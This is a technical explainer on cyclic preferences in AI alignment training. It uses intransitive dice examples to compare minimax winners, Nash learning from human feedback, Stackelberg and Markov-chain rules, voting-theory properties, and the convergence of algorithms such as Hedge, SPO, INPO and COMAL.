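A decision tree is a finite diagram of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. Gilbert and Spanjaard prove that finding the best random plan for such a tree takes only polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the tree's size. Finding the best deterministic plan is NP-hard. Every deterministic plan may lose to some other plan, so "best" here means having the smallest optimality gap among deterministic plans. For the dice, A and C tie for the smallest gap.

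The proof of hardness turns a logic puzzle into a tree. The puzzle has a number of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each satisfied by any of three settings, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". A solution is an assignment that satisfies every clause, and no known algorithm can efficiently decide in all cases whether one exists. In the tree, chance picks a variable, the agent declares it true or false, and chance then picks either a clause satisfied by that setting or a dummy outcome. Each clause also has a rival outcome in the tree. A plan is preferred to a clause's rival if it has any chance of ending at that clause, and loses to the rival otherwise. A deterministic plan that loses to no rival therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

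That construction uses outcomes that form cycles, but Gilbert and Spanjaard modify it so that the outcomes are numbers and the margin counts only wins, as with the dice. The problem is still NP-hard. Under weighted expected utility, however, some deterministic plan is always among the best, and they find one in polynomial time. So the failure of the optimality principle does not by itself make planning hard.

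Random plans are easier to optimise because they can give a branch any probability from 0 to 1. The probabilities of reaching each point in the tree then obey linear equations, so a computer can minimise the opponent's best margin by linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. A deterministic plan must give each branch a probability of 0 or 1, and the computer may have to search through the combinations.

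The tree itself can still be enormous. In Gilbert and Spanjaard's tests on random trees with two branches at every point, average computing time rose from 2.8 seconds at depth 10 to 73.7 seconds at depth 12.

### Problems that never end

A tree lists every possible history separately, which is impractical for a robot or a control system that runs indefinitely. Colaço Carr and colleagues (2026) introduce a model for such cases called the Markov decision contest, a Markov decision process in which a preference margin M between two state-action pairs replaces the reward.

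The model compares policies by their long-run frequencies. Write x(s, a) for the fraction of all steps on which a policy is in state s and takes action a. In the three-state example with p = 0.8, an agent that always goes left spends half its steps at the start, 40 per cent in the good state and 10 per cent in the bad one. The margin of one policy over another, with frequencies x and x′, is then

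Σ x(s, a) x′(s′, a′) M((s, a), (s′, a′)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of states and actions. This is Fishburn's formula again, with frequencies in place of probabilities of outcomes. Frequencies leave out the order of events, so a designer who cares about order has to record the relevant history in the state.

Theorem 5.6 of the paper states that some stationary randomised policy is optimal. Such a policy chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. No other policy beats it, not even one that remembers the whole past, provided that the rival's frequencies settle down. (They would not settle for an agent that went left for one round, right for the next ten, left for the next hundred and so on.)

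The theorem also assumes finite sets of states and actions, and a "unichain" environment, which means that under any stationary deterministic policy, there is only one set of states in which the agent can end up circulating forever. A building with two rooms that the agent can enter but never leave would violate this condition, because the long-run frequencies would depend on which room the agent entered. One simple remedy is to give every state a small chance of sending the agent back to the start.

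The proof requires that any mixture of possible frequencies also be possible. In the long run, an agent must leave each state as often as it enters it, which gives one linear equation per state. In a unichain environment, any non-negative frequencies that add up to one and satisfy these equations come from some stationary policy, which chooses action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total frequency for s. Policies with memory produce no other frequencies. Mixtures of these frequencies satisfy the same conditions, so the minimax theorem and the symmetry argument apply just as they did to mixtures of dice.

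Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses a die and throws it, forever, and policies are compared only by the long-run frequencies of the numbers thrown. The optimal stationary policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities 3/13, 3/13 and 7/13 in every round. An agent with memory could do equally well without random choice by repeating a fixed sequence of 13 throws, with three of A, three of B and seven of C, because the long-run frequencies are the same. Randomness lets an agent without memory get the same result. The fixed sequence would be a poor choice against an opponent who could see it and time each throw to match, but this criterion ignores timing.

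One of the paper's simulated tasks has the same structure as rock–paper–scissors. A two-legged walker can stand out mainly for its height, speed or stability. Height beats speed, speed beats stability and stability beats height, all by equal margins, so the optimal policy spends a third of its time on each.

Theorem 6.1 shows that an optimal policy can be found exactly in polynomial time. The usual method for such games would list every deterministic policy, which is impractical even in the earlier example of 20 states with two actions each. Colaço Carr and colleagues instead work directly with the frequencies. For any fixed policy, finding the opponent's best reply is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a long-run average reward, which is a linear program. Linear programming duality turns the opponent's minimisation into a maximisation, so the two searches can be combined into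 one program. For S states and A actions, this program has SA + S + 1 variables and 2SA + S + 1 constraints. With 20 states and two actions, it has 61 variables and 101 constraints, while the program for an ordinary reward in the same environment has 40 variables and 61 constraints.

This program requires the same assumptions as the existence theorem, and the designer must also know the transition probabilities and the margins. Even a program of polynomial size is too large to solve when the states are camera images or sentences, so large problems require approximate learning algorithms.

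### An even chance, and nothing more

When the margin counts wins, the minimax winner has at least an even chance of beating any rival policy, with ties counting as half a win. If the preferences come from many people, a randomly chosen person shown one answer from each policy prefers the minimax winner's answer at least half the time. For other margins, the minimax winner is guaranteed only that its average margin against any rival is not negative.

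An answer to one prompt may be useless for another, so Dudík and colleagues extend the idea to choices that depend on context, such as a search engine's results for different users. They treat each complete policy as a single option and average its margins over the contexts. For any finite set of policies, some random draw among them is then a minimax winner. The even chance holds only on average over contexts, so the winner may do badly for a particular user if it does well enough for others.

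The guarantee changes if the game includes the usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this version, which subtracts from each player's payoff β times that player's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference. The game is still symmetric and still has a solution, but a rival further from the reference may beat that solution when the two are compared without the penalty. For the dice, with a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the solution throws A, B and C about 38, 23 and 39 per cent of the time and loses to C by about 0.03.

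Even without a penalty, the guarantee doesn't cover the quality of the outcomes. Changing B's 6 to 600 leaves all the margins the same, so the minimax winner still throws B only 3/13 of the time. Its average roll is about 26, while an agent that always threw B would average 102.5. Similarly, if A's 1 stood for a catastrophe, it would still be the lowest outcome and the margins would not change. The minimax winner would then have a 1 in 26 chance of catastrophe. An agent that always threw C would avoid this risk, but it would lose to B in 7 games out of 12.

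## Which policy should count as the answer when preferences cycle?

No policy beats the minimax winner on average, but a designer might want other things from a policy, and researchers have proposed several other answers. The table shows the results of six rules for the dice. Rules that need a reference policy use one that throws each die equally often, with a penalty of weight β = 0.1.

| Rule | A, B, C | Die that beats the result by most |
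|---|---|---|
| Most pairwise wins (Copeland) | three-way tie | depends on the tie-break |
| Highest average win rate (Borda) | 100%, 0%, 0% | C, by 0.17 |
| Minimax winner | 23%, 23%, 54% | none |
| Equilibrium with a penalty | 38%, 23%, 39% | C, by 0.03 |
| Leader's choice | A or C | C or B, by 0.17 |
| Repeated improvement | 37%, 27%, 36% | A, by 0.04 |

### Counting contests and counting games

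The Copeland rule suits anyone who thinks a majority should settle each contest, but it leaves the three dice tied. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) mention this failure to pick a unique winner when they argue instead for a game-theoretic rule in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*.

The Borda count does separate the dice, and it ranks A first, as the fitted reward did. Halpern and colleagues explain that this rule favours widely acceptable answers over those with stronger but narrower support. Critics object that it rewards blandness.

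### Adding a penalty to the game

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, trains a language model towards the minimax winner, usually with a penalty of weight β for leaving the reference policy. A player's payoff before the penalty is its chance of winning. The equilibrium is unique, and it gives answer x a probability proportional to

ρ(x) · e^(m(x)/2β),

where ρ(x) is the reference probability of x and m(x) is the margin of x over the equilibrium policy itself. For the dice, reducing β to 0.01 gives 26, 21 and 53 per cent, which is close to the minimax winner.

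Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A preference model is more accurate on answers like those it was trained on, which often come from the reference policy. The reference policy may also be known to be safe.

As noted earlier, the penalty costs the policy its even chance against every rival, but the loss has a limit. Neither player can gain by leaving the equilibrium p, so a rival q beats p with probability at most

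1/2 + β · [KL(q) − KL(p)],

where KL is the divergence from the reference. A rival that is no further from the reference than p still cannot beat it. But a rival that always gives one particular answer has a divergence of ln(1/ρ), which can be large. When Holliday and colleagues calculated how likely real language models were to give each of four answers to a prompt, some of the probabilities were around 10⁻²⁰. With β = 0.01, the bound allows such an answer to win up to 96 per cent of the time, so the remaining guarantee is very weak.

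### Answering in turn

In Stackelberg learning, one policy, which Pásztor and colleagues call the leader, answers first. A second policy, the follower, sees that answer and tries to beat it. The follower replies with whichever die beats the leader's, so the leader picks a die whose worst defeat is smallest, which means A or C. The leader gains nothing by choosing at random, because the follower sees which die was chosen before replying.

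This gives a definite answer, which Pásztor and colleagues see as an advantage where users need consistency. The leader also picks a Condorcet winner if there is one. But picking the option with the smallest worst defeat can lead to a poor choice. Suppose three options form a cycle in which each beats the next 90 per cent of the time, and a fourth option wins 49 per cent of the time against each of them. The leader chooses the fourth option because its defeats are narrow, even though every other option beats it, while the minimax winner gives it zero probability.

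Pásztor and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to play both leader and follower. The follower received the leader's answer and a request to improve it. According to a preference model based on human ratings, the leader's answers were about as good as those of a model trained by Nash learning, while the follower's beat that model's 59 per cent of the time. The second attempt alone does not explain this result, because when the Nash-trained model revised its own answers, the revisions won only 49 per cent of the time.

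With a larger model, the follower won 45 per cent of comparisons on a benchmark that approximates human preferences, compared with 35 per cent for the leader, but it obeyed checkable instructions 62 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the leader.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) proposes revising the answer repeatedly. If the current answer is x, the next is y with probability proportional to ρ(y) · e^U(x,y), where U(x, y) measures how strongly people prefer y to x. The policy gives each answer a probability equal to the share of time this chain spends on it in the long run.

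The table uses U(x, y) = (P(y beats x) − 1/2)/β. With β = 0.1, a chain at A moves to C 67 per cent of the time, stays at A 29 per cent and moves to B 4 per cent. When β is much smaller, the chain almost always moves to the die that beats the current one, so it goes round the cycle. It then spends a third of its time on each die whatever the margins are, whereas the minimax winner depends on them.

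Koriyama and Liang argue that people naturally refine an answer one step at a time, and that planning against the worst possible opponent may be too pessimistic. They prove that the chain and the penalised game give the same policy as reward-based training when U is exactly a difference in reward. If U is slightly cyclic, the two policies differ by much less than the size of the cyclic part, so the choice between them matters mainly when cycles are strong.

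They leave the chain's voting properties to future work, but an example shows that it can give a Condorcet winner very little probability. Three options form the same strong cycle as before, and the fourth now beats each of them 51 per cent of the time. The minimax winner always chooses the fourth option. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the penalised equilibrium chooses it 27 per cent of the time and the chain 3 per cent. From any option in the cycle, moving to the next one is a much bigger improvement than moving to the fourth, so the chain rarely visits the fourth.

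### Merging populations

The minimax winner always selects a Condorcet winner, and it also behaves well when two groups are merged. Suppose the same policy is a minimax winner for each group separately. If we pool their comparisons, each new margin is a weighted average of the two old ones. The policy's margin over any rival was at least zero in both groups, so it is at least zero in the pool. (The groups must contribute in the same proportion to every pair. If one group supplies most of the comparisons between A and B and the other supplies the rest, the argument fails.)

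The Borda count has the same property, but it can miss a Condorcet winner. The Copeland rule finds a Condorcet winner, but when two groups merge, it can reject an option that came first or tied for first in both. Suppose one group has the dice's margins, so A, B and C tie for first. A second group of the same size prefers A to both B and C by 2/36, and C to B by 10/36, so A comes first. In the merged group, C beats both A and B by 2/36, so the Copeland rule chooses C.

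Adding copies of an option affects the minimax winner less than the Borda count. Adding two copies of C to the dice moved B from last place to first under the Borda count, but the minimax winner still gives the copies of C a combined share of 7/13. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies are different. If two versions of C are identical except that one beats the other by the slightest margin, the better version gets the whole share.

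The minimax winner also changes little in the earlier example from Munos and colleagues, where the answer with the highest fitted reward switched from answer 1 to answer 2 after a small shift in the population. The same shift changes the minimax winner's probabilities only from 33.5, 33.5 and 33 per cent to 33, 33 and 34 per cent.

### How much people care

Suppose answer 1 is worth 0.1 more than answer 2 to 60 per cent of users, and answer 2 is worth 1 more than answer 1 to the other 40 per cent. Answer 1 wins 60 per cent of comparisons, so it is the minimax winner. But choosing answer 2 would raise the average value by 0.34. No rule in the table, including the minimax winner, takes into account how strongly people prefer an answer.

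The best reply is that the comparisons do not contain this information. A population in which everyone cares equally could produce the same 60 per cent win rate, and then answer 1 would be better on average. Halpern and colleagues survey results by Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang on how much value a rule can lose for this reason. In their model, each person gives every answer y a value r(y) from 0 to 1, and picks y over z with probability σ(η · [r(y) − r(z)]). When η is large, people nearly always pick the answer they value more, even if the gap is small.

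Distortion measures the loss as the highest average value any policy could achieve, divided by the average value of the chosen policy, in the worst case that fits the observed win rates. For large η, no rule that sees one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion much below η/2. The minimax winner achieves this limit. Reward-based training with no penalty chooses the Borda winner, whose worst-case distortion is at least about η, twice the limit. The proven upper bound on that distortion grows as η². With a penalty, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but only compared with policies that are no further from the reference.

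This supports choosing the minimax winner, but even the best available guarantee is poor. If these approximations hold at η = 20, the minimax winner could provide as little as a tenth of the best possible average value.

Asking people better questions would help more than finding a better rule for choosing the policy. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population, and a designer can then optimise any measure of welfare. How long people take to answer may also indicate how much they care.

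### A random draw for each user

The minimax winner may give different answers to a user who asks the same question twice. This hardly matters for a question about a favourite colour, but it would be disturbing for one about a medicine. Pásztor and colleagues raise this objection for applications that need consistency and reliability.

Consistency has a drawback, however, because in a cycle every fixed choice loses to some other option. Another possibility is to use the minimax winner as a shortlist. When Ma and colleagues evaluate AI systems for a given task, they count every system that has a positive probability in the minimax winner as a winner. In the dice example, the shortlist contains all three dice.

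Pásztor and colleagues also consider a user who keeps asking until their favourite answer appears. With three equal groups whose combined preferences form a cycle, the minimax winner gives each answer a third of the time, so the user finds the favourite within two tries 56 per cent of the time and within three tries 70 per cent of the time. If a follower instead improves on each previous answer, these chances rise to 67 and 100 per cent. Koriyama and Liang use the same example and find that the average number of tries falls from three to two.

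But a uniform policy that never repeated an answer would do just as well, because the gain comes from avoiding answers the user has already rejected. The follower avoids them by moving round the cycle. Repeats are harder for a language model to avoid because it can give the same answer in different words, so a trained follower might still be useful.

### When an extra vote backfires

Monotonicity requires that an option's probability not fall when the option improves and nothing else changes. The minimax winner violates this condition. Suppose A wins 28 of 36 games against B instead of 25. Each die's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A's probability falls from 23 to 19 per cent. B now loses more heavily to A, so the policy must play C more often to compensate.

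Holliday and colleagues treat direct preference optimisation and Nash learning as voting rules and test them against conditions like this one. They prove that direct preference optimisation is always monotone. Nash learning is monotone only if β is at least 1/8 when each voter ranks the answers, or at least 3/8 for arbitrary comparisons. Munos and colleagues used β = 0.008 in their reported experiments. In one real set of rankings, with β = 0.01, an answer's probability fell from 59 to 45 per cent when a single voter moved it up.

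Raising β enough to guarantee monotonicity makes the policy less decisive. Suppose there are two answers, everyone prefers the first, and the reference policy gives them equal probability. With β = 3/8, the equilibrium policy gives the first answer 79 per cent of the time. With β = 1/8, it does so 98 per cent of the time, but this drops to 69 per cent if only 60 per cent of people prefer the first answer.

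Both methods also fail a second condition, called involvement, which requires that adding a voter who ranks an answer first does not lower its probability and that adding one who ranks it last does not raise it. In an extreme case for direct preference optimisation, an answer's probability rose from 7 to more than 99 per cent after a new voter ranked it last. This is surprising because the method's fitted scores follow the Borda count when everyone ranks every answer, and a standard random version of the Borda count satisfies involvement. But the new ballot also changes the other answers' scores, and the method magnifies those changes when β is small. The example also used an extremely lopsided reference. With a uniform reference, Holliday and colleagues found only negligible violations for direct preference optimisation but large ones for Nash learning.

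Such failures occur in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset with 1,399 sets of rankings, each covering four answers and about 17 voters. Among the sets in which changing or removing one vote could shift a probability by at least 0.01, about 5 per cent showed a monotonicity failure for Nash learning at β = 0.01, and none did at β = 0.1. Involvement failures reached about 18 per cent for Nash learning and 22 per cent for direct preference optimisation. One vote in 17 carries a lot of weight, so these rates probably overstate the problem for larger groups.

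The order of training can matter more. Direct preference optimisation multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends only on the votes, so training on two batches gives the same result in either order. In Nash learning, the factor also depends on the reference policy, which changes after the first batch. When one set of rankings was split in two, training in one order led to one answer with near certainty, and the reverse order led to another. At least 18 per cent of all the sets could be split so that the order made a difference. Developers can avoid this by pooling the votes and training once.

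A 2016 theorem shows that the minimax winner follows from a short list of conditions, and some people take this as support for Nash learning. Holliday and colleagues reply that those conditions are not clearly more compelling than monotonicity. They don't reject either method but recommend more humility about how well the methods capture people's preferences.

### Which disagreements are about values?

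A proof can show that a rule sometimes lets a vote backfire, but not how much that should count against the rule. The choice of a welfare measure is also a question of values. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but the first answer scores higher if people's values are multiplied together. It can be proved that one comparison per person is not enough to tell which answer has the higher product.

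The choice between the Borda count and a Condorcet winner also depends partly on values. In the earlier example, A narrowly beat both rivals but B won more comparisons overall. People who agree on all the numbers can still disagree about whether narrow majorities or broad support should decide.

Munos and colleagues defend the minimax winner as a better reflection of diverse preferences, but the mathematics only partly supports this fairness argument. Suppose 40 per cent of people rank A over B over C, 25 per cent rank B over C over A, and 35 per cent rank C over A over B. The minimax winner chooses A, B and C 30, 20 and 50 per cent of the time, so the largest group gets its favourite less often than a smaller one. A designer who wants each group to have its share should instead choose each group's favourite with probability equal to that group's share of people.

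The minimax winner's even chance against any rival is a better reason to use it, but how much this matters depends on whether there is a rival. A program that plays games against opponents needs this protection. It matters much less to most chatbot users, who see one answer and never compare it with another.

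## What does training do when the preferences cycle?

One way to train a policy from comparisons is to repeatedly replace the current policy with its best response, the policy that beats it by the largest margin. Suppose an agent starts by always throwing die B. The best response to B is A, the best response to A is C, and the best response to C is B, so after three improvements the agent is back where it started.

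| Round | New policy | Win rate over the previous policy | Win rate over the first policy, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | C | 58% | 42% |
| 3 | B | 58% | 50% |
| 4 | A | 69% | 69% |

On average, each new policy beats the previous one in 62 per cent of games, however long training goes on. A developer who tracked only this number would think the policy was steadily improving. Testing every version against one fixed, older opponent reveals the problem here, but that test can also mislead, because a policy can learn to beat one opponent without getting better against others. The optimality gap is a safer measure because it uses the best opponent available. In this example, it never falls below 6/36.

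### Responding to the whole history

Fictitious play, a method from 1951, differs only in that the agent responds to the average of all its past policies instead of just the latest. Gilbert and colleagues work through its first few steps on the dice, again starting with B. The agent throws B once, then switches to A. After one throw of B and two of A, the best response is still A, as calculated earlier.

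If we continue the calculation, the agent throws A four times, then C 13 times, B seven times, A ten times, C 26 times and B 12 times. It still goes round the cycle, but it has to stay with each die for longer to shift the average. After 73 games, it has thrown A, B and C 19, 27 and 53 per cent of the time, compared with 23, 23 and 54 per cent for the minimax winner. No die now beats the average by as much as 0.02.

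A version with continuous time shows why the average improves. Let p be the average policy, z its best response, and L = φ(z, p) the margin of z over p, which is the optimality gap. The average moves towards z, in the direction z − p. This changes L at the rate φ(z, z − p) = φ(z, z) − φ(z, p). A policy always ties with itself, so the rate is −L and the gap shrinks towards zero. (The best response may change along the way, but at the moment it changes, the old and new responses have the same margin.)

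Gilbert and colleagues adapt this method to an agent that does not know the probabilities in its environment. Their algorithm, SSB Q-learning, keeps a running tally of outcomes, which for the dice are the numbers rolled, and rewards each outcome by its margin over the tally. It learns the best response to those rewards with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward of each action. The tally changes much more slowly than these estimates, so the estimates have time to adjust.

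In a run of ten million steps, the shares of the three dice traced triangles that shrank around a point near the minimax winner. The point was slightly off because the agent explored by acting at random in a tenth of its episodes. If it chose uniformly among the available actions in those episodes, the triangles should converge on 26, 23 and 51 per cent, a mixture that no die beats by 0.01 or more.

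The die with the highest estimated value kept changing throughout the run. Except in random episodes, the agent always planned to throw a single die, and whichever die it picked, another beats it by at least 6/36. Only the frequencies with which it threw each die over the run approached the minimax winner.

### Small steps go round in circles

Most training changes a policy gradually. The Hedge rule, also known as multiplicative weights, updates each probability by the formula

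new p(x) = p(x) · e^(η·m(x)) / Z,

where m(x) is the margin of option x over the current policy, η is the step size, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one.

When the steps are very small, the logarithm of p(x) grows at the rate m(x). We can measure how far the policy is from the minimax winner p* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ p*(x) ln(p*(x)/p(x)).

D changes at the rate −Σ p*(x) m(x), which is minus the margin of p* over the current policy. For the dice, p* ties with every policy, so the rate is zero and D never changes. The policy therefore cannot reach p*, where D is zero, or drop any die, which would make D infinite. It follows a closed curve around p* forever. From equal probabilities, A becomes more common first, then C, which beats A, then B, which beats C, and then A again.

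*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves a much more general result for two learners in a zero-sum game. The learners may use different methods, as long as both come from a family that includes multiplicative weights. If some equilibrium uses every option, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

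Their proof also relies on a quantity that stays constant, like D. The other main fact they use is that the learning process preserves volume when they describe it by the differences between the options' accumulated payoffs. A cloud of starting points can change shape but not shrink, so the points cannot all converge on the equilibrium. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that a volume-preserving process keeps returning to where it began if it stays within a bounded region.

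If every equilibrium leaves some options unused, the learners gradually stop choosing those options and then circle among the rest. They settle only if the game has a single equilibrium in which neither player randomises. A Condorcet winner gives such an equilibrium, so a cycle among weaker options does not prevent training from settling.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues study continuous time, but real algorithms take discrete steps, which makes matters worse. For the dice, one update changes D by exactly ln Z, where Z is the average of e^(η·m(x)) under the current policy. The average of m(x) is zero, and the average of an exponential is greater than the exponential of the average unless all the margins are equal. So Z is greater than 1, and the policy moves away from the minimax winner with every update.

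For example, with η = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the first update changes them to 36, 31 and 33 per cent and raises D from 0.0885 to 0.0903. Smaller steps reduce this drift but do not remove it. As the policy spirals outwards, it chooses one die almost every time for longer and longer stretches.

### Why the average settles down

The average policy can converge even while the current policy keeps circling. Suppose the steps are tiny and the policy completes one full lap, so the logarithm of each die's probability returns to its starting value. The logarithm's total change over the lap is the sum of the die's margins against all the policies along the way, so that sum must be zero. Each die therefore ties with the average policy of the lap, which makes that average the minimax winner.

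A similar argument works for larger steps. If a die kept beating the average policy by some fixed amount, its accumulated margin would keep growing, and its probability would eventually have to exceed 1. For n options, T updates, margins between −1 and 1, and equal probabilities at the start, the optimality gap of the average iterate is at most

ln(n)/(ηT) + η/2.

With the best choice of η, this bound equals √(2 ln(n)/T), which is about 0.015 for the three dice after 10,000 updates. The last iterate has no such guarantee.

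Averaging language models is harder than averaging three probabilities, because averaging the parameters of two neural networks does not generally average their behaviour. A developer would instead have to store every version and pick one at random for each answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, object to the storage and computation this would require. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, add that, as far as they know, nobody has done it.

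### One policy playing against itself

Finding an equilibrium normally takes two learners, but Swamy and colleagues prove that one is enough when the game comes from preferences. If two copies of a policy start out identical, they face the same learning problem, because swapping the players only changes the sign of the margin. They make the same updates and stay identical, so only one needs to be trained. The average iterate approaches a minimax winner under any learning method whose average regret goes to zero, where regret is the amount the method loses by not having played the best fixed policy from the start.

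The practical version of Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) compares each new trajectory with a queue of recent ones, typically 10 to 100. The trajectory's reward is its average margin over the queue. The algorithm divides this reward equally among the trajectory's steps and passes it to an ordinary reinforcement learning method. This version returns the single policy that does best on validation data, but the proof applies to the average of all the policies.

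Swamy and colleagues tested it on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that walks on a flat surface. They divided the surface into wedges around a central point and compared trajectories by where the robot ended up. Each wedge lost to the next one around the circle, and within a wedge, positions further from the centre were better. No wedge has an overall advantage, so a minimax winner should spread its final positions evenly around the centre.

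As training went on, the robot's final position moved in full circles, with consecutive points on the path 100,000 training steps apart. The average therefore covered all the slices, but stopping training would have left a robot that favoured whichever direction it had reached. In the Reacher task described earlier, by contrast, a single policy should draw the whole circle within one run. The Ant result is only qualitative, since Swamy and colleagues could not calculate the exact minimax winner for comparison.

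Later in 2024, Wu and others published a different algorithm, for language models, that is also called Self-Play Preference Optimization and usually abbreviated to SPPO. It trains the model to match a target based on each answer's win rate against the current policy. Colaço Carr and colleagues, however, use SPPO to mean the algorithm by Swamy and colleagues.

### Turning the average into one policy

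Hedged Policy Iteration, the algorithm for Markov decision contests in Colaço Carr and colleagues' 2026 paper, does not need to store all the old policies. In every round, it measures how often the policy visits each state and takes each action, estimates how each action affects the policy's future margins, and applies the Hedge rule separately in each state. At the end, it averages the frequencies over all rounds and builds one policy that reproduces the averages.

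Averaging the action probabilities could give a different result. Suppose one policy visits a state in 90 per cent of its steps and always goes left there, while another visits it in 10 per cent and always goes right. Averaging their action probabilities would give a policy that goes left there half the time. The average frequencies give the first policy more weight in that state because it visits more often, so the new policy goes left there 90 per cent of the time.

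After K rounds, the final policy's optimality gap is at most a constant divided by √K, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. When a neural network represents the policy, the algorithm keeps samples of behaviour from earlier rounds and trains the network to imitate them. With zero imitation steps, the algorithm instead returns the last iterate, which this guarantee does not cover.

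Colaço Carr and colleagues compared Hedged Policy Iteration with SPO on 13 simulated control tasks, with ten training runs for each. Hedged Policy Iteration learned clearly faster on eight tasks and clearly slower on one. A variant that limits the size of each policy change was clearly faster on nine and slower on one. Both did better than SPO on the two tasks with intransitive preferences, Reacher and a two-legged walker. As their optimality gaps shrank, the Reacher arm's fingertip drew a larger circle and the walker divided its time more evenly among height, speed and stability.

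The other 11 tasks used ordinary rewards, so they don't test cyclic preferences. Further tests suggest that the main advantage comes from giving feedback on individual steps. SPO spreads one judgement over a whole run. Colaço Carr and colleagues found that performance fell in most environments as more steps shared a judgement.

Another weakness is that the measured gaps on the intransitive tasks may be too small. The researchers trained an opponent against each policy and recorded its winning margin, but a stronger opponent might have won by more. Plots of the arm's and the walker's behaviour agreed with the measurements, which makes a large error less likely.

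### Making the last policy converge

Language model developers would prefer the last iterate to be good enough to use. Some methods that aim for this solve the original game, whose solution is a minimax winner, while others solve the penalised game, which adds the usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

| Method | Game it solves | What converges |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging past policies | Original | Average iterate |
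| Penalty towards a fixed reference | Penalised | Last iterate |
| Penalty towards a reference that is periodically replaced | Original | Last iterate |
| Extragradient steps with a penalty | Penalised, or the original to within a chosen error | Last iterate |

Liu and colleagues tested several algorithms on a cycle of three answers. Answer b beats a 90 per cent of the time, c beats b 90 per cent of the time, and a beats c 80 per cent. The minimax winner gives a, b and c with probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. All the algorithms started with probabilities of 20, 50 and 30 per cent for a, b and c.

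Multiplicative updates circled the minimax winner and moved away from it. Repeated identity preference optimisation also circled it, because each exact round is a multiplicative update, and so did the algorithm by Wu and others. Repeated direct preference optimisation jumped between policies that almost always gave one answer. After each round, the next batch of comparisons favoured the answer that beat the current one, as in the sequence of best responses to the dice.

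### A penalty towards a fixed reference

Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) did converge in this test. It penalises deviation from a fixed reference policy with weight β, so it reached the equilibrium of the penalised game, which was some distance from the minimax winner.

The divergence calculation shows how the penalty stops the circling. Let q be the equilibrium of the penalised game and p the current policy. With very small steps, the preferences still only move p around q, but the penalty reduces the divergence at the rate

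β · [KL(q, p) + KL(p, q)].

The divergence KL(q, p) therefore falls at least as fast as e^(−βt).

A weaker penalty brings the equilibrium closer to a minimax winner but slows training. Liu and colleagues prove that if the step size η is at most β/(β² + 0.5), each update multiplies the divergence by at most 1 − ηβ/2. At the largest step size they allow, the divergence is guaranteed to halve about every 70 updates when β = 0.1, but halving it can take about 7,000 updates when β = 0.01.

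That calculation assumes the algorithm knows the exact win rates. When it has to learn them from samples, a weak penalty can slow learning far more. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, construct a problem in which the number of samples INPO needs grows exponentially with 1/β. With β = 0.01, their bound implies a 90 per cent chance that a substantial gap would remain even after 1.8 billion samples.

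This difficulty comes from exploration and has little to do with cycles. INPO compares answers that its current policy tends to give, so its comparisons may almost never include an answer that would beat them. Nan and colleagues add a separate policy to search for such answers and prove that this removes the exponential complexity.

### Replacing the reference

COMAL (Liu et al.) and Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO; Wang et al.) reach the original game's equilibrium by repeatedly solving the penalised game and using each solution as the next reference policy. The penalty doesn't have to weaken over time.

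To see why this works, let ρ be the old reference. By the formula given earlier, the penalised equilibrium q gives x a probability proportional to ρ(x) · e^(m(x)/2β), where m(x) is the margin of x over q. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

KL(p*, q) = KL(p*, ρ) − KL(q, ρ) − φ(p*, q)/2β.

The last two terms can only reduce the total, because a divergence is never negative and no policy beats p*. Each new reference is therefore closer to the minimax winner than the previous one, unless the two references are the same.

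The formula for q has the form of a multiplicative update from ρ with a step size of 1/2β, except that it uses margins over the new policy q instead of the old policy ρ. This change alone turns the outward drift into an inward one.

For the dice with β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the first equilibrium is the mixture found earlier, with 38, 23 and 39 per cent on A, B and C, and the second has about 36, 17 and 47 per cent. The divergence from the minimax winner falls from 0.089 to 0.060 and then 0.044. The optimality gap falls from 0.074 to 0.026 but then rises to 0.033, so a temporary increase in the gap does not mean that the method has failed.

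Liu and colleagues' proof assumes that some minimax winner uses every answer the initial model can give. This is reasonable for the dice but implausible for a language model, which gives a tiny probability to almost any string of words. The proof also assumes an exact solution to each penalised game. In practice it is hard to tell when training has reached one, so Wang and colleagues replace the reference after a fixed number of updates.

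The three-answer test confirmed that COMAL reaches the minimax winner. Liu and colleagues then used it to train Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, for up to 42 rounds. A larger model judged the answers during training and testing. The table shows how often COMAL's best version beat each other method's best version.

| Opponent | COMAL's win rate |
|---|---|
| Initial model | 74.5% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 70.6% |
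| Repeated identity preference optimisation | 55.9% |
| INPO, stronger regularisation | 55.2% |
| INPO, weaker regularisation | 51.3% |

The last result is too close to even to show much on a benchmark of 805 prompts. COMAL's stability is better evidence for the method, since it improved until the sixth pass through the training prompts, while both versions of INPO began to get worse after five. However, the best versions of these iterative methods could be ranked without a cycle, with COMAL first. The new reference may have helped mainly by letting the model move further from its starting point, which would be useful even with an ordinary reward.

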